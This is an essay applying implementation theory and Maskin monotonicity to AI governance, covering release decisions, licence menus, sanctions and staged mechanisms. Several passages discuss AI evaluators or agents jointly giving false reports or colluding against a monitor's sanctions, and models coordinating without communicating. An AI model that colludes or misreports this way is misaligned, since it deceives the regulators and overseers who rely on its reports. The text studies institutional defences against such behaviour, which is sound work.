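# Implementation theory and Maskin monotonicity in the design of institutions for AI

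## Stating an AI institution as an implementation problem

Implementation theory is a branch of economics that studies which collective goals a set of rules can secure when whoever writes the rules lacks information that the participants have. It is part of mechanism design, which Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, described as the "engineering" side of economic theory. A mechanism designer starts from a goal and looks for an institution that would attain it, whereas most economists start from an institution and try to predict its results. A regulator that wants only safe AI models on the market faces this kind of problem, because developers know more about their models than it does. So does a company that runs many AI agents and sees only what they do.

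Mechanism design grew out of an argument about socialism. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that central planning could match or surpass free markets, and Friedrich von Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Neither side defined its terms well enough to settle the matter. Leonid Hurwicz asked how to compare markets, plans and everything in between within a single framework. In 1960 he defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns every collection of messages into an outcome. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility, the requirement that honest participation serve each participant's own interest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) dates the field to these two papers. Eric Maskin then asked when a designer can make every equilibrium of a game a good one. He circulated his answer in 1977 and published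 it as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (1999). Hurwicz, Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the 2007 economics prize "for having laid the foundations of mechanism design theory" (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel 2007*). In 2022 Rubi Hudson ran a reading group on mechanism design for AI safety, an early attempt to bring the two fields together.

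### Three evaluators and a release decision

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer may release a model, and three evaluators have examined it. The regulator is the *designer*, who sets the rules without knowing whether the model is safe. The evaluators are the *players*. The *state* is the set of facts the designer lacks, here "safe" or "unsafe". A fuller description would include the evaluators' preferences, which the regulator also rarely knows. The possible *outcomes* are release and refusal. The *social choice rule* is the goal, written as a list of acceptable outcomes for each state: release if the model is safe, refusal if it is not. The *mechanism* is the game the regulator sets up, in which each evaluator reports "safe" or "unsafe" without seeing the other reports, and the regulator follows the majority.

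We assume that all three evaluators know the state, that each knows the others know it, and so on. Economists call this *complete information*.

The theory mostly uses *Nash equilibrium* to predict what the evaluators will do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design*, Maskin (2011) defends it as the only prediction consistent with players who maximise their expected payoff and correctly predict what the others will do. He concedes that many games have several equilibria, and that players may not know which one to expect.

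The majority game has a severe form of this problem. Suppose the model is unsafe. If all three evaluators report "unsafe", the regulator refuses release, and no evaluator can change that alone, so the truth is an equilibrium. If all three report "safe", the regulator releases the model, and a single dissenter would be outvoted two to one, so the unanimous false report is also an equilibrium. Both unanimous reports are equilibria in both states, whatever the evaluators' preferences. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, make the same point for any group of three or more. If the designer asks everyone to report the state and disregards a lone dissenter, honesty is an equilibrium, but so are many unanimous false reports.

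The majority game thus achieves *partial implementation*, which requires at least one equilibrium with an acceptable outcome in each state. It does not achieve *full implementation*, which Maskin (1999) defined as requiring that every acceptable outcome can arise as a Nash equilibrium and that every Nash equilibrium gives an acceptable outcome. If F(θ) is the set of acceptable outcomes in state θ and E(θ) is the set of equilibrium outcomes, partial implementation requires the two sets to overlap in every state, and full implementation requires E(θ) = F(θ) in every state. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, also lists *weak implementation*, which requires E(θ) to be non-empty and lie inside F(θ). Weak and full implementation coincide for a rule with one acceptable outcome per state, such as the regulator's. The majority game achieves neither, because in every state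 E(θ) contains both release and refusal, only one of which is acceptable.

Evaluators who care about safety have some reason not to settle on the false report. When a model is unsafe, reporting "unsafe" never makes the outcome worse for such an evaluator, and it makes the outcome better whenever the other two disagree. But the regulator does not know whether its evaluators care about safety or hope for more work from the developer. Evaluators who hope for more work may prefer release in both states, in which case the same reasoning favours the false report and the honest equilibrium becomes the fragile one.

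If the evaluators are AI systems, they may also give the same report without conspiring. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions (name a city, name a letter) and rewarded some of them for giving the same answer as another subject of their own kind. Independent copies of a model matched 72% of the time, and people 31%. When subjects were rewarded for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, and people 3.5%. The questions had no true answers, so the experiment did not test false reporting, but it suggests that copies with a reason to coordinate their reports would not need to communicate to do so.

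Full implementation is still sometimes possible. In an example of Maskin's, an energy authority picks one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob. It wants the fuel that both rank second, which is oil in state 1 and gas in state 2, but only the consumers know the state. Asking them to report the state fails because Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and always names state 2, while Bob prefers oil to gas and always names state 1. Instead, the authority has Alice choose Top or Bottom while Bob simultaneously chooses Left or Right. Top and Left give oil, Bottom and Right give gas, Top and Right give coal, and Bottom and Left give nuclear power. In state 1, Bob does better with Left whatever Alice does, and Alice's best response is Top. In state 2, Alice does better with Bottom whatever Bob does, and Bob's best response is Right. Each state therefore has exactly one equilibrium, which gives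 the right fuel. The game needs coal and nuclear power as possible outcomes, even though neither is chosen in equilibrium.

### Why the revelation principle leaves false reports in place

Much of mechanism design uses the *revelation principle* to avoid searching through all conceivable games. The principle is that a designer can replicate any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism with a *direct* mechanism, in which players report their private information (their *type*) and honesty is an equilibrium. To prove this, suppose that in an equilibrium of some game, a player of type t sends the message m(t). The designer can instead ask players to report their types, and treat a report of t′ as the original game treated m(t′). If a player of type t could gain by reporting t′, they could also have gained by sending m(t′) in the original game, so the original game would not have been in equilibrium.

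This carries over only the equilibrium the designer began with and establishes nothing about any others the new game may have. The principle adds nothing to the three-evaluator game, which is already a direct mechanism with an honest equilibrium.

Converting a game into a direct mechanism can bring back bad equilibria. In an example from Whitmeyer's *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026), two players each privately learn a label, 0 or 1, and report a label. Each gets 0 if both are honest or both lie, and loses 1 if only one of them lies. Joint honesty and joint lying are both equilibria, and the designer does best under honesty. Whitmeyer then adds a third message, C, and chooses the payoffs so that C is better than every lie and, once lies are ruled out, honesty is better than C. Joint honesty is then the only equilibrium, and nobody sends C in it. A direct mechanism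 lets players report only a label, so converting the game into one removes C and makes joint lying an equilibrium again.

Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds across all environments only for a designer who judges each game by its best equilibrium, and calls it a "principle of optimism". Payments can remove this restriction if players' types are statistically independent, each player cares only about its own type, payoffs are additive in payments, and payments are unlimited. A direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is honesty can then come as close as the designer likes to the result of any other mechanism. The three evaluators do not meet these conditions because they all know the same fact, which makes their types about as far from independent as possible.

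Extra messages do not always help. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) treats a principal who wants to know which workers are experts. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but so is every worker claiming to be an expert, and the workers prefer the latter. The paper requires equilibria that hold whatever the workers know about one another (*ex post* equilibria). Under this requirement, any mechanism that attains the principal's goal also has an equilibrium with the workers' favourite result. The paper credits this finding to a 1985 article by Rafael Repullo. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), which presents a general framework for AI agents, explicitly aims only for partial implementation, which requires just one supporting equilibrium.

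### A regulator and a model provider

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) state a regulatory problem in nearly all the terms above. The designer is a regulator and the players are model providers. A provider's type is the probability distribution of the evidence that its model generates under testing, such as its errors on a population of cases. The provider knows this distribution, but the regulator sees only a finite sample of the evidence and cannot see the model's weights, training data or training procedure. The social choice rule assigns "participate" to every compliant distribution and "stay out" to every non-compliant one.

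The mechanism is an entry fee C and a menu of licences. Each licence maps the observed evidence to the highest price the provider may charge for its service, up to a market-wide cap. The provider picks a licence and enters if it expects to earn more than C. The regulator succeeds if every non-compliant provider expects to earn less than C under every licence, and every compliant provider expects to earn more than C under at least one.

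The main result is that such a menu exists if and only if the non-compliant distributions form a closed, convex set. Convexity means that any random mixture of two non-compliant models is also non-compliant. Suppose the rule requires 70% accuracy on each of two groups of users. One model scores 95% on group A and 60% on group B, another scores the reverse, and both fail. A provider that sends each query to one of the two with equal probability scores 77.5% on both groups and passes, so the menu must include a licence that pays this provider more than C. But the expected value of a licence under the mixture is the average of its values under the two models, and neither exceeds C because both models are non-compliant, so no such licence can exist.

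This affects actual policy because a checklist under which a provider fails by missing any single item will usually produce a non-convex set, even if each item is unproblematic alone. The regulator can widen the prohibited set until it is convex, which shuts out some compliant providers, or it can regulate an average instead of a worst case. In a test on bird photographs, Singh and colleagues set a fee of 15 and a cap of 250. The licence of a model trained to resist misleading backgrounds grew to the cap, but an ordinary model's licence never recovered the fee.

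The set-up considers one provider at a time, whose outcome does not depend on what other providers do. This assumption removes the problem of the three evaluators, because players who do not interact cannot form a false consensus. The only multiplicity left is a tie when a provider's best licence exactly covers the fee, and the paper counts that provider as staying out. The set-up also assumes that the provider knows its own distribution, which is easier to accept for average accuracy than for rare and dangerous behaviour that may surprise the developer too.

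### Sanctions on AI systems

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about interaction. The players are AI systems, and the concern is that systems that behave well alone may collude when they meet. The designer publishes a list of prohibited actions and a graph of standings (active, warned, fined, suspended). A monitor moves each system between standings based on action logs and communication records, without looking inside any model.

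When the group plays the actions a, the institution changes a system's payoff from u(a) to u(a) − S(a), where S is the sanction for deviating from prescribed behaviour. The goal is the set of actions with the highest total payoff. If S exceeds the most that any system could gain by deviating alone from those actions, this social optimum becomes a Nash equilibrium.

That is partial implementation. Pierucci and colleagues also write that compliance becomes each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do, and the inequality they give does not establish this. It covers deviations only when everyone else complies. Consider two systems with these payoffs before sanctions:

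| | Second complies | Second deviates |
|---|---|---|
| **First complies** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **First deviates** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

A lone deviator gains 1, so a sanction of 1.5 satisfies the condition and joint compliance is an equilibrium. But if both systems deviate, each keeps 2.5 after the sanction, while one that returned to compliance alone would get 0, so joint deviation, the collusion the institution was meant to prevent, is also an equilibrium. The sanction must exceed 4 for compliance to be each system's best choice whatever the other does.

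The paper also leaves the state unspecified. If the state includes the systems' preferences, both the best set of actions and the necessary sanction depend on those preferences, and logs of past behaviour are uncertain evidence of either. The monitor is not a player. If three AI evaluators voted on violations instead, the problem of unanimous false reports would return.

### When the players know the state

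Maskin's original results assume that players have complete information. Maskin and Sjostrom see the later literature as working out what this assumption implies. They accept the assumption for some settings, but for others they prefer to model players who are themselves unsure of the state.

Copies of one model come closest to the complete information that Maskin's theorem assumes. If they have the same weights, instructions and files, each copy has the same evidence and some basis for predicting what the others conclude. The assumption fits less well once the copies use different tools or work through different documents. Similar behaviour also does not prove that copies reason about each other. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that they faced an identical copy, the models' written reasoning changed a good deal, but their success rate barely changed. If three copies share a blind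 spot and sincerely mistake an unsafe model for a safe one, redesigning the game will not help, because no player has the information that the regulator wants.

Rival laboratories read the same published results and can query each other's released products, so a rule that depends on such facts can reasonably treat them as informed. But trade secrecy keeps them from knowing the results of each other's internal tests, or what went into a model still in training. Their starting beliefs may also differ, which is why *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* drops the usual assumption that all players begin with the same probabilities.

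In the majority game, honesty was an equilibrium without added incentives because two evaluators could always outvote a liar. When only the developer knows whether its model is safe, nobody can outvote it, so the designer must give the developer an incentive to be honest before considering other equilibria. A regulator could partly restore complete information by giving several auditors the same access to the model that the developer's staff have.

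## Testing the goal with Maskin monotonicity and building the game

A designer can test a goal before building any game. The test, *Maskin monotonicity*, requires that an outcome acceptable in one state stay acceptable in another unless it falls in some player's ranking relative to some other outcome. A goal that fails the test depends on a change of state that no player has a reason to act on. For example, the goal of releasing only safe models fails if the three evaluators prefer release to refusal whether or not the model is safe.

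### The condition and its proof

Write u_i(a, θ) for player i's payoff from outcome a in state θ, and L_i(a, θ) for the set of outcomes that player i likes no better than a in that state. The social choice rule F is monotonic if, for all states θ and θ′ and every a in F(θ):

if L_i(a, θ) ⊆ L_i(a, θ′) for every player i, then a ∈ F(θ′).

Equivalently, if a is acceptable in θ but not in θ′, there must be a player i and an outcome b such that u_i(a, θ) ≥ u_i(b, θ) but u_i(b, θ′) > u_i(a, θ′). This is a *preference reversal*. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, call player i a "whistle-blower" and b a "test allocation", because i's preference for b over a shows that the state is not θ.

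To prove that monotonicity is necessary, suppose that some mechanism fully implements F and that a is acceptable in θ. Then some Nash equilibrium in θ leads to a. With the other players' equilibrium strategies fixed, the rules of the game determine which outcomes player i can reach by changing its own strategy, so these outcomes are the same in every state. They all lie in L_i(a, θ), because no player gains by deviating in θ. If L_i(a, θ) ⊆ L_i(a, θ′) for every player i, no player gains by deviating in θ′ either. The same strategies are therefore an equilibrium in θ′ and still lead to a, so full implementation requires a to be acceptable in θ′.

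The proof assumes nothing about the messages or the rules, so changing them cannot make a goal that fails the test implementable. Getting around a failed test means changing the goal, the available outcomes or the assumptions about behaviour.

The test considers only how players rank outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom point out that utilitarian goals can fail it because they depend on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another. For example, a regulator's goal of maximizing total payoff fails if it requires different outcomes in two states where every player ranks the outcomes identically.

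### A release decision with an insurer

Consider an invented regulator with three options: release, restricted release (to vetted customers, say) and hold. It wants release if the model is safe and restricted release if it is unsafe. Players 1 and 2 are businesses that profit from the model, and player 3 is an insurer that pays for accidents. All three know the state. Their payoffs are:

| | Release | Restricted release | Hold |
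|---|---|---|---|
| **Players 1 and 2, both states** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Player 3, model safe** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player 3, model unsafe** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Release is acceptable only in the safe state, so monotonicity requires it to fall below some other outcome in at least one player's ranking when the state changes to unsafe. Player 3 prefers release to restricted release if the model is safe (3 against 2) and restricted release if it is unsafe (0 against 2). Restricted release is acceptable only in the unsafe state, and it falls below release in player 3's ranking when the state changes to safe. The goal therefore passes the monotonicity test, although the other two players do not care whether the model is safe.

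Now suppose the insurer has excluded AI accidents from its policies and values the outcomes at 3, 2 and 1 in both states. No player's ranking changes with the state, so every game has the same equilibria in both, and the goal fails. The regulator therefore needs at least one player whose own interests depend on safety, even if every player knows the facts.

### Voting rules

Many familiar voting rules violate Maskin monotonicity. Under plurality voting, for example, the outcome that the most voters rank first wins. Suppose four voters rank a first, three rank b first, and two rank c first, b second and a last. Then a wins with four votes. If the last two voters swap b and c, b wins by five votes to four. Monotonicity requires a to remain a winner, because those two voters still rank a last and nobody else's ranking has changed.

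Maskin and Sjostrom report that plurality voting and the Borda rule, which awards points by rank, cannot even be weakly implemented when there are three or more outcomes and voters may hold any strict ranking. In *Maskin-monotonic scoring rules*, Doğan and Koray (2014) found that a rule that awards points by rank is monotonic exactly when it meets a certain unanimity condition, which depends on the numbers of voters and outcomes. A laboratory that has AI agents choose among three plans by plurality vote therefore cannot count on getting the plan that the most agents rank first.

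A more general result applies to any goal that assigns exactly one outcome to each state. If the players may hold any strict ranking, and at least three outcomes are each the right one in some state, the goal can be implemented only if it always follows the same player's preferences. This result doesn't apply to the release example because the regulator considers only two possible sets of rankings. Anything the regulator learns in advance about the players' interests, such as the terms of the insurer's policies, makes its task easier.

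Goals that accept several outcomes are easier to implement but may achieve little. The rule that accepts an outcome unless everyone prefers the same alternative to it is monotonic whatever the players' preferences. In the release example, this rule would accept unrestricted release of an unsafe model, because players 1 and 2 prefer no other outcome to it.

### Maskin's mechanism

*Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* contains a partial converse. With at least three players, any goal that satisfies monotonicity and a second condition, *no veto power*, can be fully implemented. The proof gives a recipe for the game. Each player simultaneously announces an outcome, a state and a whole number, and three rules determine the result:

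1. **Agreement.** If all players announce the same outcome a and the same state θ, and a is acceptable in θ, the designer chooses a.
2. **A single dissenter.** If all players but one agree in this way, the dissenter gets the outcome it announced, provided that it would like that outcome no better than a if the state really were θ. Otherwise the designer chooses a.
3. **The integer game.** In every other case, the player with the highest number gets the outcome it announced. (The lowest-numbered player wins ties.)

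The majority game failed because the regulator ignored every lone dissenter. In this game, the regulator acts on a lone dissenter's request if the dissenter would gain nothing from it were the others telling the truth. Such requests don't harm an honest majority, because a selfish player has no reason to make one unless the others are lying.

Suppose the model is unsafe and all three players announce "restricted release, unsafe". Player 1 would rather have release, but rule 2 blocks the request because player 1 prefers release to restricted release in the announced state. By changing its announcement alone, it can only replace restricted release with hold, which it likes less. The same is true of player 2, and player 3 already has its favourite outcome, so the honest announcement is an equilibrium.

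If all three instead announce "release, safe", player 3 can ask for restricted release. Rule 2 allows this request because an insurer facing a safe model would get 2 from it instead of 3. Since the model is unsafe, the request raises player 3's payoff from 0 to 2, so the false agreement is not an equilibrium.

There are no equilibria without full agreement either. If the outcome is release, player 3 can change it to restricted release. If player 3 is the lone dissenter, it can do this by asking for restricted release. Otherwise, it can make sure that no two players agree on an acceptable announcement, and then name the highest number. If the outcome is anything else, player 1 or player 2 can obtain release in the same way. Restricted release is thus the only equilibrium outcome when the model is unsafe. When the model is safe, all three players want release, and a false agreement on "restricted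 release, unsafe" is not an equilibrium because player 3 can ask for release.

Rule 2 must apply only when the outcome the majority announces is acceptable in the state the majority announces. Otherwise the two businesses, players 1 and 2, could force release by both announcing "release, unsafe". The insurer ranks release last when the model is unsafe, so it would have no permitted request. Maskin and Sjostrom's published version omits this requirement. The omission is harmless when the goal satisfies the no-veto-power condition, which this goal does not.

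### No veto power and the exact condition

The no veto power condition requires that an outcome be acceptable whenever all players, or all but one, rank it first. The general proof uses this condition only when the players do not all agree. If everyone agrees on a and θ, rule 2 lets each player i reach exactly the outcomes in L_i(a, θ). The agreement is an equilibrium only if a has not fallen in anyone's ranking between θ and the true state, and monotonicity then makes a acceptable. If the players do not all agree, every player except possibly one can win the integer game. All players, except possibly one, must therefore rank any equilibrium outcome first, and no veto power makes that outcome acceptable.

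Maskin says the no-veto-power condition is often innocuous. For example, when players divide goods among themselves, no two of them can both want the same division most, because each wants the largest share. But a safety regulator may face a release that most of the parties would profit from. In the example, players 1 and 2 both rank release first when the model is unsafe, and the condition would require the regulator to accept it. The goal violates the condition and the mechanism still works, so the condition is not necessary.

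The example works because the remaining player strongly dislikes the outcome that the other two want. Maskin and Sjostrom give a case without this protection. Three voters choose among a, b and c. The goal is to choose whichever of a and b a majority prefers, with c also acceptable if all three rank it first. This goal is monotonic. Suppose that two voters announce a, together with a state in which the third ranks b over a over c. Rule 2 then lets the third voter ask for c. If that voter's true ranking is b over c over a, and the other two rank c first, the third voter asks for c and no voter wants to act differently. But c is unacceptable because the third voter ranks b above it. The designer can repair the game by barring this request.

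Moore and Repullo (1990), in *Nash Implementation*, turned this kind of repair into a condition that is necessary and sufficient with three or more players. The condition limits what a dissenter may obtain, so that no request creates a new bad equilibrium, and requires that enough reversals remain to break every false agreement.

Some goals pass the Maskin monotonicity test unchanged even though they give every player a veto. One such goal accepts any outcome that all players like at least as much as a fixed status quo. If the status quo is to hold the model back, each player can insist on that, and the designer can still implement the goal when there are three or more players.

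### Why two players are harder

With only two players, the designer can't identify a liar from whether their reports agree. If a developer reports "safe" and its auditor reports "unsafe", the regulator knows that one of them is wrong but not which. The game must then produce an outcome that deters both from lying. Suppose a is the outcome for state θ and a′ the outcome for θ′. If player 1 plays its equilibrium strategy for θ while player 2 plays its equilibrium strategy for θ′, the result must be no better than a for player 2 in θ, and no better than a′ for player 1 in θ′. Coal and nuclear power served this purpose in Maskin's energy example. A designer that can fine both players can usually create such an outcome.

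Without such tools the prospects are poor. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler showed in 1978 that when two players may hold any strict ranking, a goal that is implementable and never selects an outcome if both prefer another must make one of them a dictator. The proof first shows that for every outcome a, one of the players must always be able to obtain a, whatever the other does. Otherwise some pair of messages leads to another outcome x, and neither player can reach a by changing only their own message. If both rank a first and x second, this pair is an equilibrium, although both prefer a. If player 1 can always obtain a and player 2 can always obtain a different outcome b, there is no equilibrium when player 1 ranks a first and player 2 ranks b first, because no outcome satisfies both. One player must therefore be able to obtain every outcome, which makes that player a dictator.

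Moore and Repullo also found the exact condition for two players. They considered this the more important half of their work because contracts and bargaining usually involve two parties. A regulator may find it simpler to add a third informed party with different interests than to meet that condition.

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, studied altruistic players using *Berge equilibrium*, in which each player's opponents jointly do the best they can for that player. They proved that the dictatorship result then holds for any number of players. With selfish players, a designer can implement every goal that it can implement with these altruists, and some others too. Berge equilibrium captures only one special form of altruism, but these results give a reason to doubt that training AI agents to help one another would make them easier to govern.

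### Finite games with fines and lotteries

Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 that the integer game is artificial. It eliminates bad equilibria by sending players into a contest with no equilibrium, since anyone can always name a higher number. The theory therefore cannot predict what players would do in that contest.

A common substitute is the *modulo game*, in which each of n players names a number from 1 to n and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines the winner. This game is finite, but players can randomise. Suppose the model in the release example is unsafe, players 1 and 2 announce "release, unsafe", and player 3 announces "restricted release, safe". Neither announcement pairs a state with its acceptable outcome, so no player can take the group out of rule 3 by changing its own announcement. If all three choose their numbers at random, each wins a third of the time whatever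 number it picks. Nobody can gain by changing, and the regulator releases an unsafe model with probability two thirds.

Chen and colleagues built a finite game without this defect. It requires *transfers* (payments, fines or rewards that the mechanism adds to a player's payoff) and lotteries over outcomes. Each player makes two reports, one on its own preferences and one on everybody's. The designer draws two players, i and j, at random. If their reports on everybody's preferences agree and j's report on its own preferences doesn't make j a whistle-blower against i's report, the designer chooses the outcome the goal prescribes for the reported state. If j is a whistle-blower, the designer usually chooses the matching test allocation.

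Whenever reports conflict or a player objects, the designer also uses, with small probability, a lottery selected by a player's report of its own preferences. The designer constructs these lotteries so that each player does strictly better by reporting truthfully. The designer fines players who disagree about someone's preferences, but rewards a player who contradicts another player's second report by repeating what that other player said about itself in its first report.

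In equilibrium, any conflict between reports or any objection would trigger the lotteries, which would make each player report truthfully about itself. The fines would then make players report truthfully about everyone else too, so the reports would agree and there would be nothing to object to. Everyone must therefore report the same state, and nobody objects. That state may be false, but monotonicity ensures that its outcome is right, because otherwise some whistle-blower would gain by objecting.

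Chen and colleagues prove that, with these tools, every monotonic goal with one outcome per state can be implemented, even with two players and even if players randomise. Nobody pays a fine in equilibrium. The general result needs these tools, because Jackson found a monotonic goal that no finite game can implement without them when randomised play is taken into account. The fines must normally exceed anything a player could gain from a change of outcome. With three or more players, the fines can be as small as the designer likes if the goal is already monotonic without transfers. If the players are AI systems, the designer also has to find a fine that affects their behaviour.

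### Players that learn by regret

Maskin argues that the weaknesses of Nash equilibrium are much less troublesome in mechanism design than in most other applications. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, are less confident, citing evidence that people often cannot do the reasoning Nash equilibrium demands. They designed a finite game for players that follow a simple learning rule called *regret matching*. After each round, a player calculates its regret for each alternative message, which is how much more it would have earned on average if it had always sent that message while the others behaved as they did. In the next round, it chooses among the messages with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to those regrets. It does not need to know the other players' preferences.

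Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 2000 that a procedure of this type leads to *correlated equilibrium*, a pattern of joint play in which no player, knowing only its own message, would gain by switching to another message. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so a designer who wants all correlated equilibria to be good has more to rule out. Banerjee and colleagues prove that monotonicity is nevertheless necessary and sufficient when the designer can use transfers. In their game, being challenged by another player costs more than any change of outcome could be worth. The learning formula in their paper is simpler than Hart and Mas-Colell's main procedure and by itself guarantees only a weaker kind of equilibrium, so their simulations are separate evidence.

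The simulations involve a buyer, who values a good at 12 or 20, and a seller, whose cost is 2 or 8. The goal is to trade one unit at a price of 6 if the value and cost are both low, and at 10 otherwise. In every run the buyer's value was 12 and the seller's cost was 8, so the right price was 10. If both players falsely reported that the value and cost were both low, the seller would receive 6 and lose 2. It could challenge the report by asking to sell half a unit for 3 and lose only 1. A seller with a cost of 2 would not ask for this, because it would earn 4 from the full sale and only 2 from the half.

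Both players began by choosing messages at random and settled on truthful reports after about 200 rounds. Under the mechanism of Chen and colleagues, the same learners typically took 2,500 rounds or more and paid much more in transfers. A third mechanism, which only approximates the goal, took about 5,000 rounds. These results apply better to AI agents that trade with each other thousands of times under stable conditions than to a release decision that a regulator makes once.

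The runs covered one of the four possible states, and the price list as a whole fails monotonicity. Suppose the buyer's value is 20 and the seller's cost is 2, but both report low numbers and trade at 6 instead of 10. The seller's reported cost is true, so only the buyer could be a whistle-blower. But raising the buyer's value from 12 to 20 adds 8 to its payoff from a full unit and less to its payoff from any smaller amount, so a high-value buyer wouldn't prefer any trade over a full unit at 6 that a low-value buyer would turn down. If trade at 6 is an equilibrium when both numbers really are low, it is also an equilibrium here, and no mechanism can rule it out.

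## What to do when the goal fails the test

Monotonicity is necessary only if the players may settle on any Nash equilibrium, care only about outcomes and payments, and can say whatever they like. Where one of these assumptions is too pessimistic, a designer can sometimes achieve a goal that fails the test. The designer can also achieve more goals by accepting an occasional wrong outcome.

### A licence fee that depends on value

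Suppose a regulator wants to charge a developer a fee equal to the licence's value to the developer, which is either $14 million or $10 million. The developer and a rival company know the value, but the regulator doesn't. If the developer receives a share q of the licence, between 0 and 1, and pays a fee of t million dollars, its payoff in millions is 14q − t or 10q − t, respectively. The rival cares only about its own money.

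A full licence at a fee of 10 is the right outcome when the value is 10, and it gives the developer 0. Every outcome that the developer likes no better satisfies 10q − t ≤ 0. Adding 4q to both sides gives 14q − t ≤ 4q ≤ 4, and a developer with a value of 14 gets 4 from a full licence at 10. The developer therefore still likes none of these outcomes better than the full licence at 10 when the value rises to 14, and the rival's ranking never changes. Monotonicity would therefore require the regulator to accept a fee of 10 in both states.

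Fees that rise with willingness to pay generally fail Maskin monotonicity. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) gives the example of a bridge that every household values at 1, until one household's value rises to 100. Building the bridge is efficient in both cases, but the designer cannot charge that household more under a monotonic rule.

### Moving in stages

Moore and Repullo's solution is to have the players move in turn. They assume that players reach a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium that remains one from every later point of the game. For the licence, the game could run as follows:

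1. The developer announces 14 or 10. If it announces 14, it gets the licence for 14 and the game ends.
2. If it announces 10, the rival may challenge. Without a challenge, the developer gets the licence for 10.
3. A challenged developer pays a fine of 20 and may then buy the licence at 12. If it buys, the rival receives a reward of 20. If it refuses, it gets no licence and the rival pays a fine of 20.

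We can solve the game backward from the last stage. If the value is 14, a challenged developer has already lost the 20 and gains 2 by buying, so it buys. The rival therefore earns 20 by challenging a false announcement. The developer would end up with 14 − 12 − 20 = −18 if it lied and 0 if it told the truth, so it announces 14.

If the value is 10, the developer would refuse to buy at 12 because it would lose 2. A challenge would then cost the rival 20, so the rival doesn't make one. The developer gets 0 by announcing 10 and −4 by announcing 14, so it again tells the truth.

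The game still has a bad Nash equilibrium. A developer with a value of 14 announces 10 and plans to refuse the offer at 12, and the rival does not challenge because it expects to pay the fine. The developer loses nothing by this plan as long as nobody challenges. Subgame perfection rules out this equilibrium because the developer would buy if it faced the offer.

Monotonicity requires a preference reversal that involves the outcome the goal prescribes. Here the reversal is between buying at 12 and going without a licence, neither of which the regulator wants, and the stages connect that choice to the first announcement. Moore and Repullo show that if there is money or another divisible good and there are at least three players, a game with at most three stages can implement any goal with one outcome per state. This also holds for two players if the designer can waste enough of the good. The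 general games are much more complicated than this one, with simultaneous moves inside each stage.

The regulator must also be willing to leave the licence unsold. Suppose a developer values the licence at 14 and is offered it at 12. If it expects a new offer at 11 after refusing, it will refuse, and a rival that foresees this will not challenge. Maskin and Sjostrom treat such renegotiation as a general problem for mechanisms that use wasteful outcomes to deter lies. The problem is worst when there are only two players.

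### How large the fine must be

*Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) tests games of this kind on people, and its online appendix gives conditions under which they work in theory. The price offered after a challenge must lie between the announced value and the next higher possible value. That price plus the fine must exceed the highest fee that an honest player could owe. For the licence, 12 plus the fine must exceed 14, so any fine above 2 is enough.

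Even that may be more than a regulator can impose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A fine of 20 is twenty times that limit, and the theoretical minimum of 2 is double it. The act concerns safety frameworks and incident reports, so it indicates only the scale of fine that a legislature may allow.

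With only two possible values, the regulator can keep the fine under the limit by setting a higher price, 13.5, after a challenge, because a fine of 1 is then enough. This stops working when the values are more spread out. Suppose the licence might also be worth 50. The price after a challenge to an announcement of 10 must stay below 14, or a developer with a value of 14 would refuse it. The fine must then exceed 36 to deter a developer with a value of 50 from announcing 10.

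### Slight doubt about the state

Solving the game backwards assumes that each company is certain of the value and certain that the other is too. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) replaces this certainty with private signals that are almost always right. Its example uses the same two values, 14 and 10, and the reasoning also applies to the licence.

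Suppose the rival's signal is wrong about 1% of the time and the developer's about once in ten thousand times. If the developer always reported its signal honestly, a rival that saw "14" and heard "10" would conclude that its own signal was wrong. If both values are equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the licence is worth 10. The rival would not challenge, so a developer that saw "14" could save 4 by announcing 10. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, and shrinking both error rates doesn't make it one if the developer's errors stay much rarer than the rival's.

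Other patterns of error bring the bad equilibrium back. Suppose that when the signals disagree, the lower one is usually right. In the bad equilibrium, the developer always announces 10 and the rival never challenges. If the rival did challenge, the developer would infer that the rival had seen "10", conclude that the licence was probably worth 10, and refuse to pay 12. That refusal is now a reasonable response, although it was an empty threat under complete information.

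Aghion and colleagues prove that if a finite staged mechanism implements a goal that is not monotonic, some arbitrarily small doubt gives the game an equilibrium with a wrong outcome. Their proof starts from the bad Nash equilibrium that, by Maskin's argument, exists whenever monotonicity fails, and shows that a suitable doubt can justify the threats that sustain it. If a goal is monotonic and has one outcome per state, a designer who can use money can implement it in a way that survives small doubts.

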